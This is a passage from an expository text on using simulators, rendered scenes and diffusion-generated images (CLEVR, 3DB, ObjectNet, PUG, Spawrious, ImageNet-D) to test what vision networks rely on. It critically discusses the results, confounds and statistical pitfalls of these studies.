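Two further comparisons fit this explanation. The best network answered 93% of property questions correctly when they contained one spatial relation, such as "left of the cube", but 78% when they contained one same-attribute relation, such as "the same size as the cube". It also scored 92% on chain questions, where one relation leads to the next (the thing left of whichever cube is behind the sphere), and 74% on tree questions, where an object has to meet two separate conditions (the thing that is both left of the cube and behind the sphere).

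However, these comparisons use different questions, so the relation isn't the only thing that varies. The position shortcut works for "left of the cube" but not for "the same size as the cube", so it may account for part of the gap between 93% and 78%. The gap would then be weaker evidence about memory.

The swapped-colour test is more controlled. Johnson and colleagues generated two versions of CLEVR. In Condition A, all cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders exchanged colours. Spheres could have any colour in both. The researchers trained networks on Condition A and tested them on both conditions.

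| Question to the best network | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a cube or cylinder | 85% | 51% |
| Material of a cube or cylinder | 90% | 81% |

The network had learned to use shape as evidence of colour. If it had chosen only among the colours it had seen on each shape, it would have scored 0% in Condition B, and if it had ignored shape, it should have stayed near 85%. Its score of 51% suggests a mixture of the two. Accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed, so the drop did not come from a general difference between the two sets of images. The drop for material was smaller, which makes sense because shape had never predicted material in training. The other networks showed no drop for material.

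The planted link between shape and colour had no exceptions, since no training image contained a red cube. Real confounds usually have exceptions, like the 50 mismatched animals in the cow and camel example. The 34-point drop shows that a network can learn to depend on a link without exceptions, but it doesn't show how strongly a network would depend on a link that has some.

### What a blind model reveals about the simulator

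CLEVR was supposed to make guessing from the question useless, and for some types of question it did. When asked for an object's colour, the blind model scored about 12.5%, as expected from guessing among eight colours. But it got 60% of existence questions right, although "yes" and "no" were equally common, and 42% of counting questions, where the possible answers run from 0 to 10.

The likely cause of the leak in existence questions is the length of the description. "Large red cube" describes fewer objects than "red cube", so the answer to a question about it is more often "no". Balancing the answers across the whole family doesn't prevent this. Suppose a family contains 50 questions with short descriptions, 30 of them with the answer "yes", and 50 with long descriptions, 20 of them with the answer "yes". Half of all the answers are "yes", but a program that says "yes" to short questions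 and "no" to long ones is right 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

The simulator could not make the answers to counting questions equally frequent. Scenes have at most ten objects and most questions concern only some of them, so high counts are rare. Always giving the most common answer scored 35%. The best network's score of 52% should be read with this imbalance in mind, since it is far above the 9% expected from guessing evenly among eleven numbers but only 10 points above the blind model.

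The blind baseline gives only a lower limit on how much a dataset leaks, because a better language model might find cues that this one missed. It also can't detect shortcuts in the image, such as the position shortcut, because it never sees the picture. A network may also not use a cue that is available, as with the hospital traces in X-rays.

### After the networks solved CLEVR

Newer methods soon overcame the weaknesses found in 2016, at least on CLEVR itself. *CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites seven papers on methods with near-perfect accuracy. A network that still guessed on attribute comparisons could not score this high, so the failure came from the earlier designs and not from neural networks in general.

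Many models with near-perfect scores on ordinary CLEVR did substantially worse on the swapped-colour test, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of visual tests. More detailed training on the steps of the programs and more varied training data reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. A network can evidently answer questions like those in its training almost perfectly without treating colour and shape as independent.

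Liu and colleagues also found that CLEVR made some objects too easy to identify. The simulator includes each of an object's colour, material, size and shape in the description with a probability of one half. The resulting descriptions often fit very few objects, so a network can find the right one without using its relation to other objects. In their own dataset, CLEVR-Ref+, the task is to mark the objects that a phrase describes, such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". Liu and colleagues chose its descriptions so that the number of matching objects varied more.

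The most accurate network Liu and colleagues tested, IEP-Ref, was adapted from one that had nearly solved CLEVR. Its score is the area shared by the marked and correct regions, divided by the total area the two cover. Even when given the correct program for each phrase, it scored 0.895 for phrases with one spatial relation and 0.647 for phrases with a same-attribute relation. The three other systems they tested also scored lower on same-attribute phrases. Same-attribute relations therefore seem difficult for some reason other than the limitations of the 2016 networks, although marking regions is a different task from answering questions.

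### Do the gains carry over to real images?

Johnson and colleagues did not treat accuracy on CLEVR as a goal in itself, noting that a program written by hand for its few shapes might do well and still be useless on photographs. Hudson and Manning (2019) add in *GQA* that CLEVR has so few kinds of object that a network can memorise all the combinations instead of learning to reason about them.

Hudson and Manning's dataset, GQA, applies CLEVR's method to photographs. Software generated more than 22 million questions, each with a functional program, from scene graphs that people made for about 113,000 images. Hudson and Manning then discarded questions to make the answers less predictable, but they deliberately kept common answers more frequent than rare ones. Researchers can therefore control GQA's questions, but the images are fixed and the answers depend on human annotations.

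| | All questions | Open questions | Questions with two possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 41.1% | 22.7% | 61.9% |
| MAC | 54.1% | 38.9% | 71.2% |
| People | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.2% |

MAC was one of the leading designs on CLEVR. It was also of some use on photographs, since on GQA it beat the winner of the 2017 VQA competition, which scored 49.7%. But it was only 13 points better than the blind model and 35 points worse than people. It also contradicted itself. When Hudson and Manning asked questions whose answers followed from ones MAC had already got right, it answered only 81.6% correctly, compared with 98.4% for people.

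Hudson and Manning trained MAC on GQA, so its low score there isn't due to a sudden change from shapes to photographs. The score also doesn't show that MAC's reasoning fails, because GQA has 1,878 possible answers, many kinds of object and some annotation errors, any of which may lead to a wrong answer. CLEVR was designed to avoid this mixture of causes.

Researchers can also make the language more realistic without changing the images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) describes CLEVR-Humans, a variant with questions that people wrote. Success on it would show that a network can understand less predictable wording, but the images are still rendered shapes.

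Balancing GQA reduced guessing less than one might expect. Hudson and Manning report that models that are not shown the image correctly answer 67% of two-answer questions and 27% of open ones on VQA v2, only about 5 points more than on GQA for each type. They consider some guessing acceptable because an educated guess is reasonable for people and machines that have no better information. That is true of a system in use, but guessing makes a test less informative about whether the system can see.

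### Making the rule configurable

Each question in CLEVR specifies what the network has to work out. *V-LoL* (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simulator in which the network instead has to discover a rule from images and labels alone. The simulator renders toy trains in the style of CLEVR and labels each one eastbound or westbound, following a rule that the user writes as a short logic program.

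Under one rule, called Theory X, a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car, or if a car with a barrel is somewhere behind a car with a golden vase. Another rule requires a car whose position in the train equals both its number of loads and its number of axles. Helff and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images for each rule. The networks did reasonably well on Theory X but much worse when they had to compare numbers.

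Helff and colleagues altered test images in two ways to see whether the networks had learned Theory X itself. In the first test, they swapped the loads on westbound trains that had the barrel in front of the vase, which makes the trains eastbound. In the second, they removed the roofs from eastbound trains that had the vase in front of the barrel, which leaves the trains eastbound. They compared ordinary image networks with Aleph and Popper, two programs that search for logical rules. These programs can't read images, so Aleph was given the train parts that a neural network had recognised. In the results below, Popper was given the true list of parts.

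| System | Accuracy before and after swapping loads | Accuracy before and after removing roofs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a convolutional network | 85.4% → 30.0% | 99.4% → 29.4% |
| Vision Transformer | 79.4% → 49.5% | 98.9% → 51.1% |
| Recognition network with Aleph | 99.8% → 98.0% | 99.8% → 100% |
| Popper with the true parts | 95.7% → 3.6% | 100% → 36.1% |

Swapping the loads reverses the correct answer. A system that ignored the order of the loads would give the same answer before and after the swap, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. Popper's add up to 99.3% and ResNet18's to 115.4%, so the swap had little influence on either. A roof on a short car is enough to make a train eastbound, and in the second test both systems often changed their answer to westbound once the roofs were gone. They had probably learned the half of Theory X about roofs on short cars and largely ignored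 the half about loads.

Helff and colleagues conclude that neural networks are easily misled by such changes and that systems with explicit logic are more robust. Popper's results don't fit this conclusion well. Popper searched for explicit rules using perfect information about every train, but the rule it produced still ignored the order of the loads. A simpler rule must have fit most of the labels in the training data, although Aleph found a better one from similar data. More examples might also help the image networks, since their ordinary accuracy improved substantially with 10,000 training images.

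Experimenters can write any rule, but Helff and colleagues warn that a complicated one can restrict which trains fit it and so create unintended confounds. Every label is still correct under the rule, but a network may be able to predict it without using the rule.

### Vision-language models on generated scenes

The systems in these experiments learned from CLEVR or V-LoL images. Current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures after training on large collections of images and text, are usually tested on generated scenes but not trained on them. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by having them list the objects in generated scenes of 10 to 20 shapes. In crowded scenes, models often attach a property to the wrong object, especially when several objects share some features but not others. This resembles the difficulty with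 combinations of colour and shape in 2016, but these models were not misled by a deliberate link between the two. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

More recent tests try to separate the possible causes of an error. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes two of CLEVR's counting questions about the same image and adds a third, which asks for the sum or difference of the two counts, or asks which is larger. Because both counts are known, researchers can tell a model that miscounts from one that counts correctly but combines the numbers wrongly. But the images and original questions have been public since 2016, so a model may have seen them in training.

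A simulator also lets researchers control leakage, here how much the text reveals about the answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) pairs pictures of coloured objects with different texts. One text lists every object with its colour, which is enough to answer a counting question without the picture. Another gives the same list without the colours, and a third is the same length but about something else. Comparing a model's answers across these texts tests whether it still uses the image when the text makes the image unnecessary. An image-blind baseline cannot test this.

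*CVT-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out how objects would be arranged from another viewpoint, using 5,703 questions about 100 new scenes made with CLEVR's renderer. The models recognised the labelled objects in these scenes correctly, so recognition is unlikely to explain their mistakes about position. The benchmark applies the same procedure to 100 real indoor scenes, where two people checked the objects and relations by hand. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also starts with generated squares, shapes and objects, then checks its findings on 2,687 photographs.

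Researchers also use CLEVR's renderer to create training data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) added shapes such as crosses and pentagons and generated about a million scenes to study how learning to describe images and learning to produce them affect each other.

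## 3DB, rendered objects checked against real photographs

3DB uses rendered objects to test classifiers trained on photographs. Most of the networks tested on CLEVR were also trained on it, so their results don't show what a network trained on photographs relies on. To measure the gap between simulation and reality, 3DB's makers rebuilt some of the scenes in a real room.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) uses its simulator to examine ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, mostly from the web, sorted into 1,000 classes such as "lemon" and "coffee mug". ResNet-18 correctly classifies 69.8% of the photographs held out from training. The researchers didn't retrain it on rendered images, so any tendencies it showed in the simulator came from photographs.

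### Controls, search and logs

A 3DB user supplies 3D models of objects and surroundings, then chooses which factors, called controls, to vary. Some controls change the scene before rendering, including the object's orientation and surface material, the lighting, and the camera's position. Others alter the rendered image, for example by degrading its quality. Users can also write their own controls.

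Ten orientations, ten camera positions, ten zoom levels and 20 backgrounds make 20,000 possible images of a single object, so 3DB uses a search policy to select which combinations to render. The built-in policies sample values on a regular grid or at random, and users can add one that concentrates on settings where the network has made mistakes. Rendering is the slow step, taking about 15 seconds for each image with a complex background. Leclerc and colleagues reached around 100 images per second only by using many processors at once.

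A random sampling policy estimates the network's accuracy over the ranges the user chose. A policy that searches for mistakes finds more of them, but the number it finds is a poor measure of how common they are.

For each image, 3DB logs the settings and the network's prediction. It can also store a map that links every pixel to a point on the object's surface. Researchers can use the same set of images to compare accuracy by background, zoom, or which part of the object was visible.

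### Backgrounds, light and zoom

Leclerc and colleagues collected 3D models for 16 ImageNet classes and rendered them in 20 settings, with random positions, orientations and sizes. The background mattered much more for the lemon and the orange than for the tennis ball. Objects in general were also harder to recognize in some settings. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard.

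Leclerc and colleagues then rendered one coffee mug in 408 settings. The network recognised it best against backgrounds with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst against those with tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". A network that relied on context should have done best indoors, where mugs usually are. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that clutter explains the result, because the network made more mistakes on backgrounds with more edges. Context may still play a part, since a cluttered scene can suggest other objects. When the mug was on a pavement, the network's second most common answer was "traffic light", although there was none.

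The background control also changes the lighting, because each setting is a panoramic photograph that supplies the light falling on the object. Moving a mug from a field to an office therefore changes both its surroundings and its illumination, and the comparison can't separate their effects. To test the clutter explanation directly, a researcher would need to add or remove clutter while keeping the light the same.

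3DB can also reveal *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. ResNet-18 was generally very accurate on the orange at double zoom, but failed at the same zoom in a well-lit mountain scene. Averaging over all backgrounds would have hidden this failure.

### Texture against shape

Most photographs of a cat show both its outline and its fur, so a network could recognise it by either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Each image combined an object and a texture that all four networks they tested had recognised separately.

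People and networks then chose among the same 16 categories. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training data. They repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Relying on texture isn't always a mistake, because a cat's fur is useful evidence of its class in a way that the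 grass behind a cow isn't. Researchers are still working to measure and increase networks' use of shape, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

The repainted pictures look unnatural, which might confuse a network. Leclerc and colleagues therefore gave 3D objects new surfaces. They combined eight objects, including a mug, a hammer and a teapot, with seven animal skins, and rendered them in many poses. (The paper's text gives the number as eight, but a footnote lists ten objects.) Among images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original surface, the new skins reduced accuracy by 90–95%.

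The network's wrong answers usually matched the animal skin, which is evidence that it was using texture. The fall in accuracy alone doesn't show this, since the network might have failed on a zebra-striped hammer simply because it was unfamiliar. The exception was the pitcher, which the network most often called a vase whatever its surface. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the vases in ImageNet have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape. This fits the result from the repainted pictures, where varying the texture in training also made the network rely more on shape.

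### From a heatmap to a cup of coffee

Researchers can use 3DB to form and test hypotheses. In one investigation, Leclerc and colleagues used the logged surface maps to colour each point on an object by the network's accuracy when that point was visible. The network was less accurate on the mug when its inside was visible.

The researchers noticed that the mugs in ImageNet photographs usually had coffee in them. This suggested that the network partly relied on the coffee to recognise the mug. ImageNet alone could not confirm this, because its photographs of full and empty mugs would probably differ in other ways too.

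The researchers wrote a new control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. They then rendered the mug from viewpoints that show its inside, changing only the liquid at each viewpoint. The network gave the same answer for all the liquids at only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. As the share of water or milk increased, "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle" became more common. One researcher took less than a day to get from the hypothesis to this result.

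The experiment shows that the liquid affects the answer, but the 20.7% figure for stable viewpoints makes this seem to matter more often than it does. A viewpoint counts as stable only if no mixture changes the answer, so adding more mixtures can lower the figure but never raise it. Some changes are harmless, such as calling a mug of milk a "cup", although ImageNet treats cups and coffee mugs as different classes. A change from one wrong answer to another also makes a viewpoint count as unstable, and this network often misclassified the rendered mug.

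The result also doesn't fully explain the heatmap. If missing coffee were the only reason for the lower accuracy, a mug full of coffee should be as easy to recognise from above as from the side. The inside of a mug may also be hard to recognise because photographs seldom show it.

### Rebuilding the scenes in a room

To test whether these weaknesses exist outside the simulator, Leclerc and colleagues built a 3D copy of a real studio, matching its shape, materials and lighting. They collected physical objects that already had 3D models and scanned others. They then varied each object's pose and location in the simulated studio and chose ten rendered scenes per object, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified.

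The 3DB researchers recreated each simulated scene by putting the real object in the same place. A phone app laid the rendering over the camera's view to help them line up the two. They then ran ResNet-18 on the resulting photographs. In 85% of cases, the model was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

We need to compare this with the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the simulation told us nothing, and the network got a share $q$ of the photographs right regardless of how it had done on the renderings. It would then agree on a share $q$ of the scenes that it had got right in simulation and $1-q$ of those it had got wrong. Half of the scenes are of each kind, so the expected agreement is

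$$\tfrac{1}{2}q+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)=\tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever the value of $q$. Without the balanced selection, a high figure could be misleading. If the network got 90% of both renderings and photographs right, for example, unrelated results would already agree 82% of the time. Compared with 50%, an agreement of 85% is strong evidence that the simulation predicts something about the photographs.

The 85% is the average of two agreement rates, one for simulated failures and one for simulated successes, because there were equal numbers of each. Someone looking for weaknesses needs the first rate, which is how often a simulated failure is also a real one. It could be as low as 70% if agreement on successes was 100%. Two different wrong answers also count as agreement, so the network may fail on the photograph for a different reason. Agreement on borderline scenes could be lower if the chosen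 scenes were clear successes and failures.

Agreement was lower for metal objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. The usual scanning method can't capture how metal reflects light, and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so they stay fixed to the surface instead of moving as real reflections do when the object or the camera moves. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the surfaces by hand and think more precise adjustment might help, but say that confirming this would take a larger study. The ranking of individual objects is uncertain because each had ten photographs, so a single photograph changes an object's agreement rate by 10 percentage points.

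### Why the bowl scored so badly

In another comparison, simulation and reality seem to disagree far more. Before the other experiments, Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background, to check that ResNet-18 could recognise it. They also give the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class. The results for eight classes are:

| Object | Rendered on white | ImageNet photographs |
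|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 100% | 76% |
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% |
| Golf ball | 95% | 82% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |

Leclerc and colleagues say the rendered objects were correctly classified "at a reasonable rate", but the bowl and the mug were not. Both were still among the objects with the most reliable agreement in the room.

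The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The room experiment compared renderings of an object with photographs of that same object. The table compares renderings of one bowl with photographs of many different bowls, often with food in them or on a table. If a particular bowl is hard to recognise, the network can fail on both its rendering and its photograph, and those two outcomes will match. The simulation can therefore accurately predict how the network does on that bowl but poorly estimate how it does on bowls in general. A white background may also remove context that the network normally uses.

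Using one object per class is thus a serious limitation, even with thousands of images of each object. The room experiment varied pose and location in one carefully copied room, so it can't confirm most of the earlier findings, including those on the 408 backgrounds, animal-skin surfaces and liquids. It also used only ResNet-18, and a network that relies more on fine surface detail might respond differently to renderings, which reproduce such detail less well than photographs do.

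### ObjectNet, photographs taken to order

Researchers can also control factors in real photographs by telling people how to take them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, asked thousands of online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, a program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. The worker's phone displayed a box in the required position, with two faces labelled, and the worker aligned the object with it. Workers saw no example pictures, because these might have influenced which chair or mug they picked.

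Choosing the room at random reduces the problem with CounterAnimals, where photographs with unusual backgrounds also differed in other ways. But photographs taken in randomly chosen rooms don't form counterfactual pairs, since a chair in a bathroom and a chair in a kitchen usually belong to different people.

ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, selected from 95,824 that workers took. The workers earned about $10 an hour and spent about a minute and a half per object, or about 25 cents for each photograph taken and 48 cents for each one kept. Barbu and colleagues provided no training set and forbade others to train on the images. They also put a one-pixel red border around every image so that researchers could tell if it had ended up in training data.

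Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, using the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Accuracy was 40–45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, apparently in percentage points. ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-18, got only 29% right on ObjectNet. Seven people asked to name the objects in the scenes got about 95% right, a result Barbu and colleagues call preliminary.

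To test whether the networks did poorly merely because they were unfamiliar with this style of photograph, Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the images. Accuracy rose to 39% with eight images per class and to 50% with 64. On other datasets, eight images per class had typically added about 37 points. They conclude that the controlled factors cause the difficulty. But retraining only the last layer doesn't change the features the network extracts from the image, so retraining the whole network might have helped more.

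The 3DB paper also tries to measure how much room, camera angle and rotation each affect accuracy. For each class, it ranks the rooms from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averages the results across classes. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst, and the corresponding gaps were 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation. The paper argues that these gaps explain much of the low accuracy.

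But ranking the rooms separately for each class creates a gap even if the room has no effect. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. If the network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, the best of the four would still beat the worst by about 15 points on average by chance. The expected gap is smaller for classes that the network almost always gets wrong, but chance could account for much of the reported effect of background. This affects how much of the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet we can attribute to each factor, but not the size of the overall drop.

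*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) raise a different objection. The networks had learned to classify pictures of individual objects, but ObjectNet's pictures show whole scenes with several objects. Some of the drop could therefore come from ambiguity about which object to name. The 2021 paper tests networks on the objects alone, using boxes drawn around them in 18,574 images. Barbu and colleagues defend ObjectNet by noting that the objects are mostly in the centre of the picture and seldom hidden.

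Other properties remained outside the researchers' control. Workers could photograph only objects they owned and could move safely, and they chose where in the room to put them. Some kinds of object tend to have particular colours or to appear in somebody's hand. Others are hard to balance at unusual angles, so rotation still depends on the object's class. A renderer can show a teapot standing on its spout because rendered objects need no physical support.

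The six networks date from 2012 to 2018. Over those years, accuracy rose on both ObjectNet and ImageNet, but the gap between the two hardly narrowed. That gap isn't a reliable estimate for current models, which have different designs and far more training data.

### More factors and more objects

*PUG* (2023), by researchers at Meta and in Montreal, uses a video-game engine to test newer networks on more varied objects than 3DB. One of its datasets, PUG: ImageNet, has 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes, compared with 3DB's 19 models from 16 classes. The researchers started from a standard scene and changed one factor at a time, such as the object's size or surface, the background, or the brightness of the light. Other test sets, including Spawrious and ImageNet-D, use diffusion models, which generate pictures from text. The PUG researchers preferred a game engine because a generative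 model may ignore part of its instructions.

The table gives results for four of the 11 models tested. ViT-Base and Swin both use attention to combine information across the image. This version of ViT-Base had additional training on a larger set of ImageNet photographs.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Size varied | Surface varied | Background varied | Light varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
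| ViT-Base | 84.3% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| CLIP, large version | 72.8% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

ViT-Base was slightly better than Swin on ImageNet but worse on every factor in the simulator. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the rendered images, but with only 11 models, they could have missed a fairly strong relationship. For backgrounds, their figures give a correlation of about 0.44, which would have to exceed 0.6 to be significant.

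3DB's backgrounds also change the lighting, and the low scores for light show why that matters. Those scores depend on how far the researchers dimmed or brightened the scene, so they don't show that light is the most important factor in real photographs. The PUG researchers also didn't photograph matching real scenes, so some of the difference from ImageNet may come from a simulation-to-reality gap.

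In *A3D* (2022), Wang, Mu and colleagues used rendered objects to train networks as well as test them, and measured how the training affected performance on real photographs. Their simulator has 48,716 3D models in 40 classes, with 563 materials and 480 environments. They generated 21 training sets of 200,000 images each. One set had the full variety, and each of the others restricted one factor, sometimes to a single value. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on new rendered images with the full variety. They also retrained each network on photographs of pets, flowers and birds, and tested it on other photographs of the same kind.

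| Variety in the rendered training images | Accuracy on varied rendered images | Average accuracy on photographs after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 83.2% | 79.6% |
| One material | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| One object per class | 46.9% | 79.0% |
| One camera angle | 46.8% | 79.2% |
| One environment | 20.4% | 76.0% |

Using only one camera angle lowered the network's score by 36 points on rendered images but by less than half a point on photographs after retraining. The environment was the most important factor in both tests, but for these tasks, variety in the other factors mattered much less on photographs than the rendered test suggested. Retraining probably made up for most of the missing variety, since the real photographs show animals and flowers from many angles. The result might therefore be different for a network trained on rendered images and tested on photographs without retraining.

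In A3D, as in 3DB, the environment supplies both the background and the lighting. Wang and colleagues propose separating them in future work, which would show whether a network trained on rendered images benefits more from varied backgrounds or varied lighting.

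## Spawrious and ImageNet-D, test images made by diffusion models

A text-to-image diffusion model can make a picture from just a sentence, called a prompt, whereas renderers such as 3DB's need a 3D model of every object they show. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the prompt to predict the noise in the current picture, then removes part of it. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

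This makes the model a simulator configured with text. Replacing "in the snow" with "in the desert" changes the background, and fur, sand and fog usually look more photographic than they do in a rendered scene. The control is less exact than with a renderer, which places an object at known coordinates and can log every property. A diffusion model leaves no record of the scene except the prompt, which the image may not match.

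### Four breeds of dog in six places

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to make *Spawrious*, a set of dog images in which breed is confounded with surroundings. They filled a prompt template with a breed, coat colour, pose, location and time of day, added fixed phrases such as "highly detailed", and gave the prompt to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They varied coat colour, pose and time of day so that dogs of one breed wouldn't all look alike.

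Stable Diffusion sometimes left out the dog when generating pictures for Spawrious, so the researchers had a captioning network describe each picture and kept only those whose captions contained keywords such as "dog". A search for "dog" would still let through a labrador drawn in place of a bulldog. The published dataset has 152,064 pictures.

In the one-to-one version, each of the four breeds has its own usual background, and all four share another one. In one of the two training sets, 97% of each breed's pictures have its usual background and 3% have the shared one. In the other, the split is 87% to 13%. These percentages set the strength of the confound. Some training methods can also use the difference between the two sets as a hint that the link between breed and background is unreliable.

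In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two different ones. Every training picture follows this pattern, and the test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. The table shows one example of each version.

| Breed | One-to-one (easy), training | One-to-one (easy), test | Many-to-many (hard), training | Many-to-many (hard), test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
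| Bulldog | Desert, some beach | Dirt | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Jungle, some beach | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Dirt, some beach | Desert | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Snow, some beach | Jungle | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |

A network that used only the background would be right about 94% of the time on the one-to-one training pictures. It would be right half the time on the many-to-many training pictures, because the background narrows the choice to two breeds. It would score zero on both tests, because each test picture has a background that appeared only with other breeds in training.

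### What the training methods scored

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on these pictures, using ordinary training and five methods meant to reduce reliance on confounds. GroupDRO minimises the error on the group where it is largest. IRM, the method proposed in the paper on cows and camels, is meant to make the network use features that predict the label in the same way in every training set. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE penalise differences between the features the network computes for different training sets. The last column of the table gives the average over all six versions of the test, two of which the table omits.

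| Training method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, hard | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 75.5% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| GroupDRO | 80.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 54.4% | 70.2% |
| CausIRL | 89.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
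| CORAL | 89.7% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 68.0% | 77.5% |

All the methods scored 98–99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds, so the networks could tell the breeds apart against those backgrounds. Their mistakes on the test also depended on the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one version, for example, the ordinary network's most common mistake was labeling dachshunds in snow as labradors, the breed usually shown in snow during training.

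The scores don't show that many-to-many confounds are harder in general. Ordinary training did better on the easy many-to-many version than on any one-to-one version. Lynch and colleagues also chose the difficulty levels by how well an ordinary classifier did on them, and they offer no theory of why one set of backgrounds is harder than another.

The ranking of methods is not stable either. MMD-AAE had the best average with the smaller ResNet-18, but it did no better than ordinary training with ResNet-50. Other researchers have since obtained quite different scores on the hard many-to-many version. *Order Matters* (2026) reports 43.0% for ordinary training, while *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 74.9% with a ResNet-50. Lynch and colleagues got 58.7% with the same kind of network. The 16-point difference between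 the two ResNet-50 scores is larger than the gain from any of Lynch and colleagues' five methods. In the newer ResNet-50 experiments, CORAL scored slightly below ordinary training.

Roder and Schweighofer's own method did better, at 85.7%. It uses a few hundred labelled pictures to learn to separate dogs from backgrounds, then pastes each dog onto other backgrounds during training. This supplies the exceptions that the many-to-many training pictures lack. An earlier method that uses outlines of the dogs also scored 85.7%.

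They also tested CLIP without training it on Spawrious, so it could not have learned the planted confound. It scored 92.8% on the same version, which suggests that most of the pictures do show the requested breed. The check isn't fully independent, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text component to process prompts. CLIP may also still rely on backgrounds. On Waterbirds, which pastes photographed birds onto land or water scenes, it got only 60.0% right, compared with 93.6% for an ordinarily trained network. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dog pictures are common in CLIP's training data.

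A method's success on Spawrious may therefore not carry over to other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 training methods on established benchmarks and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. They didn't test Spawrious. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the intended use.

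### ImageNet-D and its hard pictures

ImageNet-D tests networks that have already been trained, as 3DB does, whereas Spawrious plants a confound in the training data. To make ImageNet-D, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, changing one of the three at a time. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather".

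Most of the generated pictures were easy to classify. The large version of CLIP got 94–96% of them right, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) all got wrong. They call the four *surrogate models* because they stand in for the models that others will later test.

Graduate students then checked the pictures. After them, online workers answered whether they could recognise the object in each picture and whether it could be used as that object. Each task included an obvious match, an obvious mismatch and two repeated pictures, and the researchers discarded the answers of workers who failed any of these checks. The 679 workers who passed reached 91.09% agreement on a sample.

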